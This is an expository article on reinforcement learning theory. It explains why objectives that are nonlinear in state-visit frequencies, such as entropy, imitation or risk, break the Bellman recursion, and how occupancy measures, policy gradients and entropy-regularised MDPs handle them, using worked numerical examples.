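# Why objectives other than expected return break the Bellman recursion, and how policy optimisation copes

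## How the Bellman equation solves the ordinary problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a controller that restocks a warehouse, learns from experience to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Its standard tool is the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s and which breaks a long sequence of choices into one small choice per state. The equation requires the goal to be an expected sum of rewards. A sum of fixed rewards does not in general express goals such as exploring a building evenly or driving the way an expert drives. For most such goals the Bellman equation fails, and researchers work instead with how often the agent visits each state.

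### States, policies and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s′|s,a) that the next state is s′, and a distribution p₀ over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The first users of these models, in the late 1940s and 1950s, mostly used them to manage inventories, where the state is the stock on the shelf and the action is the size of the next order (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

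A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action. It is stationary if it depends on the current state alone, and history-dependent if it also uses the past. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Following a policy produces a run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that run is

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. One can also read 1−γ as the chance that the process stops after any given step. Because transitions are random, two runs of the same policy can have different returns. The ordinary problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

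Trying every policy is impractical, because even an MDP with 20 states and 4 actions has 4²⁰ stationary deterministic policies, about 1.1 trillion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts Bellman's approach with the classical one, which treats all the stages as one big optimisation with a variable for each stage. The classical approach scales just as badly with the number of stages.

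### The recursion

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The return splits into the first reward and everything after it, and everything after it is again a return, discounted once, from the next state. For a stationary policy this gives

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ].

Now write V(s) for the highest value that any policy can reach from s. The Bellman equation for V replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

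V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

There is one equation and one unknown for each state.

A two-step example, which follows one of Grand-Clément's with the states renamed, shows how to use the Bellman equation. The agent begins in a state called Start, where it can stop or continue. Stopping leads to Fair, which gives a reward of ½ on every step forever. Continuing leads to Fork, where the agent can go left or right. Going left leads to Good (reward 1 on every step) with probability ¾ and to Bad (reward −1 on every step) with probability ¼. Going right swaps these probabilities. Start and Fork give no reward, and γ is ½.

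The calculation works backwards from the end. A reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so V(Good) = 2, V(Fair) = 1 and V(Bad) = −2. At Fork, going left is worth ½ × (¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2) = ½ and going right is worth −½, so the agent goes left and V(Fork) = ½. At Start, stopping is worth ½ × V(Fair) = ½ and continuing is worth ½ × V(Fork) = ¼, so the agent stops and V(Start) = ½. The comparison at Start used only the value of Fork, not the plan that achieves it.

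Most MDPs contain loops and so have no last state to begin from. Value iteration instead starts from any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest gap between any two guesses by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution and the guesses converge to it. In the MDP with 20 states and 4 actions, one sweep takes roughly 20 × 20 × 4 = 1,600 multiplications, and with γ = 0.9 about 44 sweeps cut the error a hundredfold. Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, computes the exact values of the current policy and switches every state to the action that looks best under those values. It repeats these two steps until no state needs to switch.

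A policy with memory cannot achieve a higher expected return than V(s), and the proof matters later because each step relies on the return being a sum of rewards. Suppose the agent follows any history-dependent policy for one step from s, and we then add the discounted value V(s′) of the state it lands in. The policy chooses some mixture of actions, and V(s) is already the maximum over actions, so the expected total is at most V(s). Repeating the argument shows that the same bound holds if the agent follows the policy for H steps before we add the discounted value of the state it has reached. As H grows, discounting shrinks that final term to zero, leaving the policy's own expected return. The stationary policy that takes a maximising action in every state is therefore optimal from all states at once, so the plan that is best at the start is still best when the agent is halfway through it.

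### Visit frequencies

The second way to describe an MDP leaves values aside and counts visits. The occupancy measure of a policy is

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted frequency with which the policy takes action a in state s. The factor 1−γ makes the entries add up to 1, so d is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. (Grand-Clément leaves the factor out, and his frequencies add up to 1/(1−γ).) Write d(s) for the sum of d(s,a) over actions. In the example, the policy that stops has d(Start) = ½ and d(Fair) = ½. The policy that continues and goes left has ½ on Start, ¼ on Fork, 3/16 on Good and 1/16 on Bad.

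Not every distribution is possible, since an agent can be in a state only if it started there or came from somewhere. Separating the first step from the later ones in the definition of d gives the flow constraints, one for each state s′:

d(s′) = (1−γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σₛₐ P(s′|s,a) d(s,a), with every d(s,a) ≥ 0.

The left side is the time spent in s′, and the right side is the flow into it. Under the policy that continues, Fork receives nothing from the start distribution and γ × d(Start) = ½ × ½ from Start, which gives the ¼ above.

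These are finitely many linear equations and inequalities, and the set of points that satisfy them is bounded. Such a set is a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners like a cube or a pyramid, usually in many more than three dimensions. The occupancy measure of every policy lies in it, including those of history-dependent policies. Conversely, each point d of the polytope comes from a stationary policy, which one recovers by dividing:

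π(a|s) = d(s,a) / d(s).

If d(s) = 0, the agent never visits s, so the policy can take any action there and is usually set to uniform. The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of the stationary deterministic policies.

Averaging two occupancy measures differs from averaging two policies, as another of Grand-Clément's examples shows. At a junction, action 1 leads to room 1 and action 2 to room 2. In room 1, action 1 leads to a prize and action 2 to a dead end, and in room 2 it is the other way round. "Always action 1" and "always action 2" both reach the prize. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that tosses a coin everywhere and ends in the dead end half the time. The average of their occupancy measures includes no visits to the dead end. Dividing as above recovers a policy that tosses a coin at the junction, then takes action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room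 2, so it always reaches the prize. The expected return can therefore dip between two good policies when their action probabilities are averaged, and an optimiser that works directly on those probabilities has to handle this.

For problems that end after a fixed number of steps, the construction is the same except that each step has its own table of frequencies. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses this form, in which the frequencies at each step must match the flow out of the previous step. The recovered policy may then depend on the step as well as the state.

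### The return as a linear function

Expected return has a simple form in terms of d. Multiply it by 1−γ, which changes the scale but not the ranking of policies, and collect the terms that belong to each state-action pair:

(1−γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]
= (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a)
= Σₛₐ r(s,a) × (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)
= Σₛₐ r(s,a) d(s,a).

The first step moves the expectation inside the sum, which is valid because of the discounting, and the second swaps the order of the two sums. In the example, the policy that stops scores ½ × ½ = ¼, which is 1−γ times its value of ½. The policy that continues and goes left scores 3/16 − 1/16 = ⅛, which is 1−γ times its value of ¼.

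The ordinary problem is thus a linear programme: maximise a linear function of d over a polytope. Standard methods such as the simplex algorithm solve it. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at some corner, and the corners correspond to the deterministic policies, so this also shows that the agent needs neither randomness nor memory.

Grand-Clément also gives the linear programme in terms of values: find the smallest V for which V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) holds for every state and action. The two programmes are duals, meaning two descriptions of one problem with the same optimum, provided that the objective in the value programme weights each V(s) by p₀(s). This weighting can produce wrong values for states where p₀(s) = 0. In the example, only V(Start) would count, so a solver could return V(Fork) = 1, twice the true value, without breaking a constraint or worsening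 the objective. Stopping and continuing would then look equally good at Start, and an agent that broke the tie the wrong way would earn ¼ instead of ½. Giving every state a positive weight prevents this.

The recursion works because expected return is linear in d. The coefficient on d(s,a) is the fixed reward r(s,a), so a visit is worth the same whether it is the agent's first or its thousandth, and whatever the agent does elsewhere. To make its next decision, the agent needs to know only its current state. Once the values of the next states are known, it can choose its action in each state separately, without considering how that choice changes the worth of choices in other states.

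### Concave functions of the visit frequencies

A general utility replaces the sum with an objective F(d), which may be any function of the occupancy measure. The most tractable case is a concave F, whose value between any two points is at least as high as the straight line joining its values at those points. A linear F is the borderline case because it lies exactly on that line. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) minimises a convex function, which is the same as maximising its negative, a concave function.

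The gradient ∇F(d) is the list of slopes of F at d, one for each state-action pair, and each slope is the rate at which F rises as that entry of d grows. Slopes describe F only near d. For a concave function they also give a limit that holds everywhere, the tangent bound: for any other point d′,

F(d′) ≤ F(d) + ∇F(d) · (d′ − d),

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The right-hand side is the flat surface that touches the dome at d, and the dome never rises above it. It follows that a concave function has no false summits. If no small move within the polytope improves F, then no large one does either.

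Entropy, −Σ d log d, is the standard example. It measures how evenly a distribution is spread. The function x log x is convex (lecture notes, MIT's *Nonlinear Optimization*, 2024), so entropy is concave. Suppose an agent spends 0.9 of its time in one state and 0.1 in another. The entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.33. The slope for each entry is −(log d + 1), which *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) uses as the reward for exploration. The slope is −0.89 for the common state and 1.30 for the rare one, so shifting time toward the rare state raises the entropy. The tangent bound puts the entropy of an even split at no more than 1.20. The true value is 0.69, because the two slopes approach each other as the split evens out, whereas a linear objective's slopes would stay constant.

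The goals that do not fit the ordinary problem differ in how far they depart from it:

- In even exploration the agent tries to spread its visits over all the states, for instance by maximising the entropy of d.
- In imitation, also known as apprenticeship learning, the agent tries to match the visit frequencies of an expert, for instance by making the squared distance between the two occupancy measures small.
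- Constraints put a limit on a second expected total, such as fuel, so that spending in one state leaves less for the others, although the problem remains a linear programme in d when the limit is linear.
- Risk concerns how returns vary from run to run, which the expected return hides: a certain 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100 have the same mean.
- For diversity of behaviour, one trains several policies together so that each visits states the others avoid, and the usual measure of their difference is convex in the occupancy measures, so that maximising it loses the guarantee against false summits.

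## What breaks when the objective is not linear in visit frequencies

Suppose an agent starts in state A or state B with probability ½ each. From A it always moves to X, and from B it chooses between X and Y. The run then ends. The goal is to make the final state as unpredictable as possible, so the objective is the entropy of that state over many runs. This entropy is a concave function of the visit frequencies at the final step.

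If the agent chooses Y at B, half of the runs end in X and half in Y, so the entropy is −½ log ½ − ½ log ½ = 0.693. If it chooses X, every run ends in X and the entropy is 0. The right choice at B is therefore Y.

If A leads to Y instead of X and everything else stays the same, choosing Y at B sends every run to Y, for an entropy of 0, while choosing X gives 0.693. The best action at B changes from Y to X, although nothing at B or after it has changed.

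The Bellman recursion cannot produce this flip because it compares actions at B using only what can happen from B onwards, which is the same in both versions of the problem. It would therefore give the same action in both, which is wrong in one of them. So B has no value in the ordinary sense. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) states that the value function is not well defined for such objectives.

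### Which assumption fails

Changing the objective does not change the transition probabilities, so the Markov property still holds. The next state after B depends only on the action taken there, not on how the agent reached B.

The recursion also assumes that the objective adds up over time, so that it splits into a first reward and everything after it. This causes no trouble in the example, where only the final state counts, but other general utilities violate the assumption. If F is the entropy of all visits during the run, frequent early visits to a state make later visits to it worth less, so what remains to be gained depends on what the policy has already done.

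In the example, averaging over chance no longer works. The expected return before a chance event is the average of the expected returns after it. This follows from the tower property of expectations, which says that averaging within each branch and then across branches gives the overall average. *A Nash-Type Fictitious Game Framework to Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control Problems* (2019) points out that a nonlinear function of an expectation lacks this property. When the agent plans to choose Y at B, the final state is certain once the agent has reached either A or B. The entropy within each branch is therefore 0, and so is the average over branches, but the entropy over all runs is 0.693.

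The entropy of the final state equals the average entropy within the branches plus the mutual information between the final state and the branch, which measures how much knowing the final state reduces uncertainty about the branch. Under the plan to choose Y, the final state determines the branch, and all 0.693 comes from the mutual information. A recursion that averages entropy over branches leaves this term out.

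Suppose we run the recursion anyway, using the entropy within each branch as the value. A has value 0. At B the recursion picks a fair coin toss, with value 0.693, so the start has value 0.347. The true entropy of this policy is 0.562, because a quarter of the runs end in Y, and the best achievable is 0.693. The recursion therefore returns the wrong policy and the wrong value for that policy. It maximises the entropy of the agent's own choice, which is a different problem that does have a Bellman equation.

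How much breaks depends on where the nonlinear function is applied. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that divide something scarce among several people, such as spare buses between a city and its suburbs. A function C combines the people's individual costs into one social cost, for example by taking the largest.

- If the controller applies C to the actual costs at each step and then takes the expectation, every state-action pair has a fixed social cost. The problem is an ordinary MDP, whatever C is.
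- If it applies C to the expected costs of each step, the objective still adds up over time, but the states at any one step are coupled, and the controller cannot choose the action in each state separately.
- If it applies C to the expected total over all steps, the objective no longer adds up over time either.

The A/B example belongs with the expected costs of a single step, since it applies entropy to the expected visits at the end.

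Hall and colleagues note that the controller can still work backwards when states are coupled, if it optimises over all states jointly at each step. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this idea into a full Bellman equation, in which the "state" is the whole distribution over states and the "action" is a rule for every state at once. The value of a distribution is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the next distribution. In the example, the distribution with ½ on A and ½ on B does have a value, 0.693. When F is a function of all the visits in a run, the enlarged state must also include the frequencies accumulated so far.

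This repair requires a lot of computation. An ordinary value function for an MDP with 20 states has 20 entries, but there are about 20 million distributions over those states even if we count only those whose entries are multiples of 0.1. When the transition probabilities are known, the current distribution and the rule determine the next distribution, so the agent can make its whole plan at the start without losing anything. The recursion over distributions then solves the same problem as maximising F over the polytope directly, but with far more work.

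### Plans that stop being best

Suppose the agent plans to choose Y at B, arrives at B, and then plans again with the same goal. It can no longer take the branch through A, so the final state depends only on its choice at B. From there, choosing by a fair coin flip gives an entropy of 0.693, while the original plan gives 0. The agent would therefore drop its plan, and if it did so on every run, the entropy measured from the start would fall from 0.693 to 0.562.

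This is time inconsistency. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) calls preferences time-inconsistent if the best plans made at two different moments prescribe different actions for some situation that both plans cover. In the example, the two moments are the start and the arrival at B, and the situation is B. Bellman's principle of optimality rules this out. In his words, after the first decision "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state it led to.

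Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, analyse such problems where part of the payoff is a nonlinear function G of the expected final state. They give two reasons why Bellman's principle fails: G is applied to an expected value, as entropy is here, and the payoff may depend on the agent's current state, as when an investor's appetite for risk changes with their wealth. Because the optimal policy then depends on the time and state at which it is chosen, they look for an equilibrium instead of an optimum. They treat the problem as a game with one player for each moment, who controls only the action at that moment, and look for a policy from which no player gains by deviating, given what the later players will do.

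In the example's equilibrium, the player at B tosses a coin and the entropy from the start is 0.562. An equilibrium makes sense for investors who cannot bind their future selves, but not here, because a general utility is judged once, from the start distribution, and an agent that executes a fixed policy does not reconsider. Time inconsistency does matter for any method that replans from the current state at every step. Such replanning is harmless with an ordinary reward, but with a nonlinear F it can lead the agent away from the optimal policy.

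Besides a nonlinear F, a discount factor that changes from step to step can cause time inconsistency. *A Nash-Type Fictitious Game Framework to Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control Problems* cites the hypothesis that people overvalue present consumption and discount more steeply between now and the near future than between two distant dates. Risk measures such as the variance of the return are nonlinear in the probabilities and have the same problem.

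### Randomness and the starting point

In the ordinary problem one deterministic policy is best from every state, so the start distribution does not matter. In the example, the best policy may have to be random, and it depends on the odds of the first chance event. Let β be the probability that chance picks B, and let q be the probability that the agent then chooses Y. The final state is Y with probability βq, and the entropy is highest when βq = ½. If β is at least ½, the agent can achieve this with q = 1/(2β). If β is smaller, q = 1 brings βq as close to ½ as possible.

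| Probability of B (β) | Best probability of Y at B (q) | Entropy reached | Best entropy of a deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |

Only the start distribution differs between rows, and the best policy at B changes with it. An agent trained where B is as common as A would do badly where it always starts at B, even though it knows everything about B. The last row is also the problem the agent faces when it arrives at B, so time inconsistency and dependence on the start distribution have the same source.

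Random policies win in the last two rows because a concave function can have its highest point inside the polytope, away from the corners where the deterministic policies lie. When β = 1, a method that always returns a deterministic policy returns the worst possible one. (A limit on an expected total, such as fuel, can also make a random policy best, because the limit cuts off corners of the polytope.)

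Memory, by contrast, still brings no advantage, because F depends on the policy only through its visit frequencies, and a stationary policy can always reproduce those. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues note this in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) before restricting their search to stationary policies. The argument holds only when F acts on frequencies averaged over all runs.

### Would a cleverer reward do?

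Designers of reinforcement learning systems express many goals by choosing rewards, but this doesn't work for every concave F. For some, no fixed reward r(s,a) has exactly the policies that maximise F as its optimal policies, so the problem can't be reduced to solving the Bellman equation for such a reward.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that a fixed reward with the same optimal policies as F need not exist. Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but for some choices of F, such as entropy, there are MDPs in which no deterministic policy is optimal. The example with β = 1 shows this. Only the fair coin maximises the entropy, but a reward that makes the coin optimal must be the same for X and Y, so "always X" and "always Y" are optimal for that reward too.

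Instead of exact agreement between the two sets, the designer could require only that every policy optimal for r also maximises F, so that whatever the learning algorithm returns is good. A reward that meets this requirement exists exactly when some deterministic policy maximises F. If such a reward exists, it has a deterministic optimal policy, and by the requirement that policy maximises F. Conversely, if a deterministic policy maximises F, its visit frequencies are a corner of the polytope, and some linear function is highest at that corner alone. The coefficients of that function are the required reward.

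With β = ½, a reward of 1 for ending in Y meets the weaker demand, because it makes the agent choose Y at B. But to write this reward, the designer must already know that the agent should choose Y there. If A leads to Y instead, the same reward makes the agent always end in Y, which gives an entropy of 0.

The condition that every policy maximising F also be optimal for r is too weak to be useful on its own, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

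A fixed reward can also fail to rank deterministic policies correctly. Suppose the agent has the same choice at A as at B, with β = ½. Of the four deterministic policies, the two that send A and B to different final states have an objective value of 0.693, and the two that send them to the same final state have a value of 0. Under any fixed reward, a policy's return is half its return through A plus half its return through B. The two better policies together use each of the four choices once, and so do the two worse ones, so both pairs have the same total return. The better policies therefore cannot both have a higher return than both worse ones.

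In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs, and show that each kind includes tasks that no reward on states and actions can express. In one of their examples, a policy picks one of two actions in each of two states, and three of the four policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes these three optimal also makes the fourth optimal, because the three together use every action in every state, so every action must be optimal. If the acceptable policies may differ in value, a lower reward for the second action in both states works, because the unacceptable policy, which takes the second action in both, then comes last. Allowing different values does not help when the agent chooses at both A and B, since there the sums are equal. Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time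 algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does.

The lemma also covers rewards that depend on the past. Such a reward is an ordinary reward in a larger MDP whose state is the whole history, and that MDP also has an optimal deterministic policy. An agent that starts at B has no history on which to base its first action.

The most promising candidate is the gradient of F at the optimum. If d\* is the best occupancy measure, no small move away from it raises F, so d\* also maximises the linear objective with coefficients ∇F(d\*), though other measures may maximise it too. At the fair coin, the slopes for X and Y are both −(log ½ + 1) = −0.31, so all policies earn the same, and an algorithm given this reward may output "always X". Zahavy and colleagues make the same point using duality, showing that an optimal dual variable,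 which corresponds to this reward, is not generally enough to recover the policy.

A reward that changes with the policy does work. In *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022) prove that a policy maximises a concave F exactly when it is optimal for the reward ∇F(d) computed from its own visit frequencies d. They interpret this as a game among a large crowd of agents, where the reward for being in a state depends on how many others are there. The crowd is in equilibrium when no agent can gain by changing its policy. The fair coin is an equilibrium, but "always X" is not, because a single agent that went to Y would get more reward.

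This condition identifies a solution but doesn't give a way to reach one. Suppose an agent starts at B and chooses Y with probability 0.1. The slope is higher for Y, the rarer state, so if the slopes are used as the reward, the best policy is "always Y". Under that policy the agent never visits X, so the slope for X becomes infinite and the next policy is "always X". The agent alternates between these two policies forever, and both have an entropy of 0.

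The lemma also matters in inverse reinforcement learning, where one watches an agent and infers the reward it is maximising. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, restate the lemma and illustrate its effect with a ship's captain. Reaching port A gives a reward of 10 and port B 5, while entering shark-infested water gives −100. A narrow route to port A maximises expected return, but the captain is tired, knows that mistakes are likely, and takes a more forgiving path to port B. Çelikok and colleagues model such a captain as maximising reward minus a penalty for straying from low-effort habits, which is a concave utility. The true reward then lies outside the set of rewards that would make the observed route optimal in the ordinary sense, so standard methods cannot recover it even from unlimited observations. They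 can always fit a reward of zero everywhere, since it is consistent with any behaviour, but that tells the observer nothing about what the captain wants. Çelikok and colleagues therefore redefine the set of candidate rewards so that a reward may depend on d as well as on the state and action.

### The same difficulty in policy space

Another approach is to search over policies directly, without using values, by adjusting the probabilities π(a|s) to raise F. This is often necessary in practice because maximising F over the polytope, though a concave problem, requires a variable for every state-action pair and the full table of transition probabilities. Hazan and colleagues give chess and Go as examples with too many states, and Atari games as examples where the transitions are unknown.

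The problem is not concave in the policy, however. Suppose the agent, rather than chance, decides between A and B, and A leads to X as before. The agent goes to B with probability b and chooses Y there with probability q, so it ends in Y with probability bq. The policy with b = 1 and q = ½ and the policy with b = ½ and q = 1 both have an entropy of 0.693. Averaging their action probabilities gives b = q = ¾, a policy that ends in Y with probability 9/16 and has an entropy of 0.685. If entropy were concave in the policy, the averaged policy would have an entropy of at least 0.693.

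Hazan and colleagues prove that the entropy of the state distribution is not, in general, concave in the policy. Their counterexample is an MDP with six states and two actions, in which two policies each spread the agent evenly over three final states but their average does not. They also show that the curvature comes from applying the transition table repeatedly. This table, P_π, gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under π, and it is linear in the policy. But the state distribution after t steps comes from applying P_π t times, so action probabilities at different steps multiply, as b and q do.

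The ordinary return dipped in the same way in the example of the junction and the prize, so entropy is not the cause. For the same reason, Milosevic and Scherf argue that a nonlinear utility makes deep reinforcement learning only a little harder. Methods that improve a neural-network policy by small steps already have a non-concave problem to solve when the reward is ordinary, and they need only the slopes of F at the current policy. Milosevic and Scherf make an exception for Q-learning, which learns action values from the Bellman optimality equation, because that equation does not describe the optimal policy of the nonlinear problem.

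Even for local improvement, which this argument covers, the example shows a remaining difference between expected return and entropy. Consider the policy with b = q = 0, which always goes to A. Changing b alone has no effect because the agent would still choose X at B, and changing q alone has no effect because the agent never reaches B. A small-step method therefore has no direction in which to improve. It would also get stuck here with an ordinary reward of 1 for ending in Y, but the agent could then use the Bellman equation to work out that B is worth visiting, since B has a value of 1 (without discounting) even if no run goes there. When the objective is entropy, B has no such value.

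Away from such unvisited states, the dips are less harmful than they look. From b = q = ¾, lowering q to ⅔ returns the probability of Y to ½ and the entropy to 0.693. The dip between the two good policies contains no suboptimal local maximum. Zhang and colleagues trace this to F being concave in the occupancy measure, even though it is not concave in the policy probabilities. They use this property, called hidden concavity, to prove that a policy gradient method can reach the global optimum.

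## Nonlinear objectives that keep a Bellman equation

The recursion still works for some nonlinear F. In the A/B example, it maximised the entropy of the agent's own choice, even though that entropy is nonlinear in the visit frequencies.

### Reward plus action entropy

The action entropy at a state s is H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is there. Suppose that on every visit to s the agent earns its usual reward plus τ times this entropy, where the "temperature" τ > 0 sets how much randomness is worth. Since π(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s), the objective as a function of d is

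F(d) = Σₛₐ d(s,a) [ r(s,a) − τ log( d(s,a) / d(s) ) ].

The logarithm makes F nonlinear. In a one-step problem with two actions and no rewards, F is 0 for a policy that always takes the first action and 0 for one that always takes the second. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 gives the average of their occupancy measures, but F is then 0.693τ. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) proves that F is also concave for MDPs that may contain loops.

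To derive the recursion, write V(s) for the highest expected total from s, entropy bonuses included, and let

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

be the value of taking action a and continuing optimally. Because the bonus depends on the whole distribution over actions, the maximum now runs over distributions instead of single actions:

V(s) = max over π(·|s) of Σₐ π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) ].

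Let Z = Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) and p(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Z, so that the p(a) add up to 1. Then Q(s,a) = τ log p(a) + τ log Z, and substituting this into the sum gives

τ log Z − τ Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / p(a) ).

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to π(·|s). It measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative and equals zero only when they coincide. The best choice is therefore π(·|s) = p, and what remains is the soft Bellman equation:

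V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

In a problem with one state, two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and τ = 1, where the run ends after the choice, V = log(e + 1) = 1.313. The agent chooses the first action with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. V is the sum of 0.731 in expected reward and 0.582 in entropy. Always taking the first action would score 1, and choosing each action half the time would score 1.193. As τ shrinks, the formula approaches the ordinary maximum. At τ = 0.1, the value is 1.000, and the agent takes the second action about once in 22,000 tries.

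The recursion also carries the entropy of later choices back to earlier ones. Suppose the agent first chooses between this two-action state and another state whose only action has reward 1.1, with τ = 1 and no discounting. Without the entropy bonus, it would choose the other state. With the bonus, the two-action state is worth 1.313, so the agent chooses it with probability 0.553. An agent that counted the entropy of its present choice but not of its later one would value the two-action state at 1 and choose it with probability 0.475.

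### A test for other objectives

The recursion works here because a visit to s is worth the expected reward plus τH(π(·|s)), and this amount depends only on the policy at s, not on how often the agent visits s or what it does in other states.

This is compatible with the result that no fixed reward r(s,a) can stand in for some concave objectives, such as one maximised only by choosing between two actions with equal probability. The reward here depends on the whole distribution over actions. If we treat each distribution as a single action, it earns a fixed reward in each state, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with infinitely many actions. The earlier proof applies to this MDP, so memory does not help and one policy is best from every state at once. In the original MDP that policy is random, but it does not depend on the start distribution, and the agent has no reason to abandon it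 partway through a run.

The same reasoning covers a wider class. Suppose F is a sum over states, F(d) = Σₛ fₛ(d(s,·)), and each term scales in proportion to its argument, so that doubling all the entries d(s,·) doubles fₛ. Since d(s,·) = d(s) π(·|s), each term equals d(s) fₛ(π(·|s)), and

F(d) = Σₛ d(s) fₛ(π(·|s)) = (1−γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ fₛₜ(π(·|sₜ)) ].

This is an expected sum again, and for continuous fₛ its Bellman equation is

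V(s) = max over π(·|s) of { fₛ(π(·|s)) + γ Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }.

To apply the test, suppose the agent takes each of two actions in s with probability 1/2, and the share of time it spends in s rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The table gives the contribution of s to several objectives.

| Objective | d(s) = 0.1 | d(s) = 0.2 | Doubles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, at 1 per visit | 0.100 | 0.200 | yes |
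| Action entropy | 0.069 | 0.139 | yes |
| Minus the KL divergence from a reference policy with odds 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.051 | −0.102 | yes |
| State entropy | 0.230 | 0.322 | no |
| Entropy of state-action pairs | 0.300 | 0.461 | no |
| Minus the squared distance to an expert who spends 0.1 on each action | −0.005 | 0 | no |

Action entropy and the KL penalty keep a Bellman equation because they multiply d(s,a) by a term that depends on d only through the ratio d(s,a)/d(s), which doesn't change when both double. State entropy contains log d(s), so its contribution per visit to s falls as visits become more common, from 2.30 at d(s) = 0.1 to 1.61 at d(s) = 0.2. The value of a visit therefore depends on how often s is visited in the rest of the run.

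Passing the test is sufficient for a Bellman equation but not necessary. The cube of the expected return fails it, yet it has the same best policies as the expected return, because cubing preserves the order. (Among objectives on the distribution of returns, exponential utility is the analogous exception.)

### Regularised MDPs

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, study objectives that subtract a penalty Ω(π(·|s)) at each visited state, where Ω is any strongly convex function of the action probabilities, such as negative entropy. They prove that each sweep of value iteration still shrinks the largest gap between two guesses at the value function by a factor γ, so the method has the same convergence guarantee as in the ordinary problem. They also prove that the optimal policy is unique, which it is not in the ordinary problem when two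 actions tie.

Ω determines how the agent randomises. With entropy, every action has positive probability, however bad it is. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin also cite the Tsallis entropy, whose penalty is half the sum of squared probabilities, up to a constant. With this penalty, the agent always takes the first action in the state with rewards 1 and 0. If the rewards are ½ and 0, it takes the first action with probability 0.75.

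Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any convex penalty on the action probabilities is also convex in the occupancy measure, so F stays concave. If the penalty is strictly convex, a limit on a second total, such as fuel, can be replaced by subtracting fuel use, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward. Under a mild condition on the limit, there is a weight for which this unconstrained problem has exactly the same solution as the constrained one. Without the penalty, several policies can tie for optimal at the right weight, including some that break the limit.

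Regularisation changes the problem, so the optimal policy for the regularised problem can earn less ordinary reward than the optimal policy for the original one. In the example with rewards 1 and 0, the loss is 0.269. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin bound the loss by the range of the penalty divided by 1−γ, which for action entropy is τ log(number of actions)/(1−γ). With 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 1.39.

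Penalising distance from the agent's previous policy instead of a fixed one can remove this bias, because the penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing. Neu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid world with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, where the agent had to learn the transition probabilities as it went. Value iteration with a fixed uniform reference and a fixed temperature never found the best path. Methods that updated the reference found it occasionally, when the temperature was neither too high nor too low.

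### Action entropy is not exploration of states

Action entropy and state entropy can favour opposite behaviour. In a long corridor, an agent that moves left or right with equal probability at every step has the highest possible action entropy, but it visits only about 16 different cells on average in 100 steps. An agent that always goes right has no action entropy and visits 101 cells once each.

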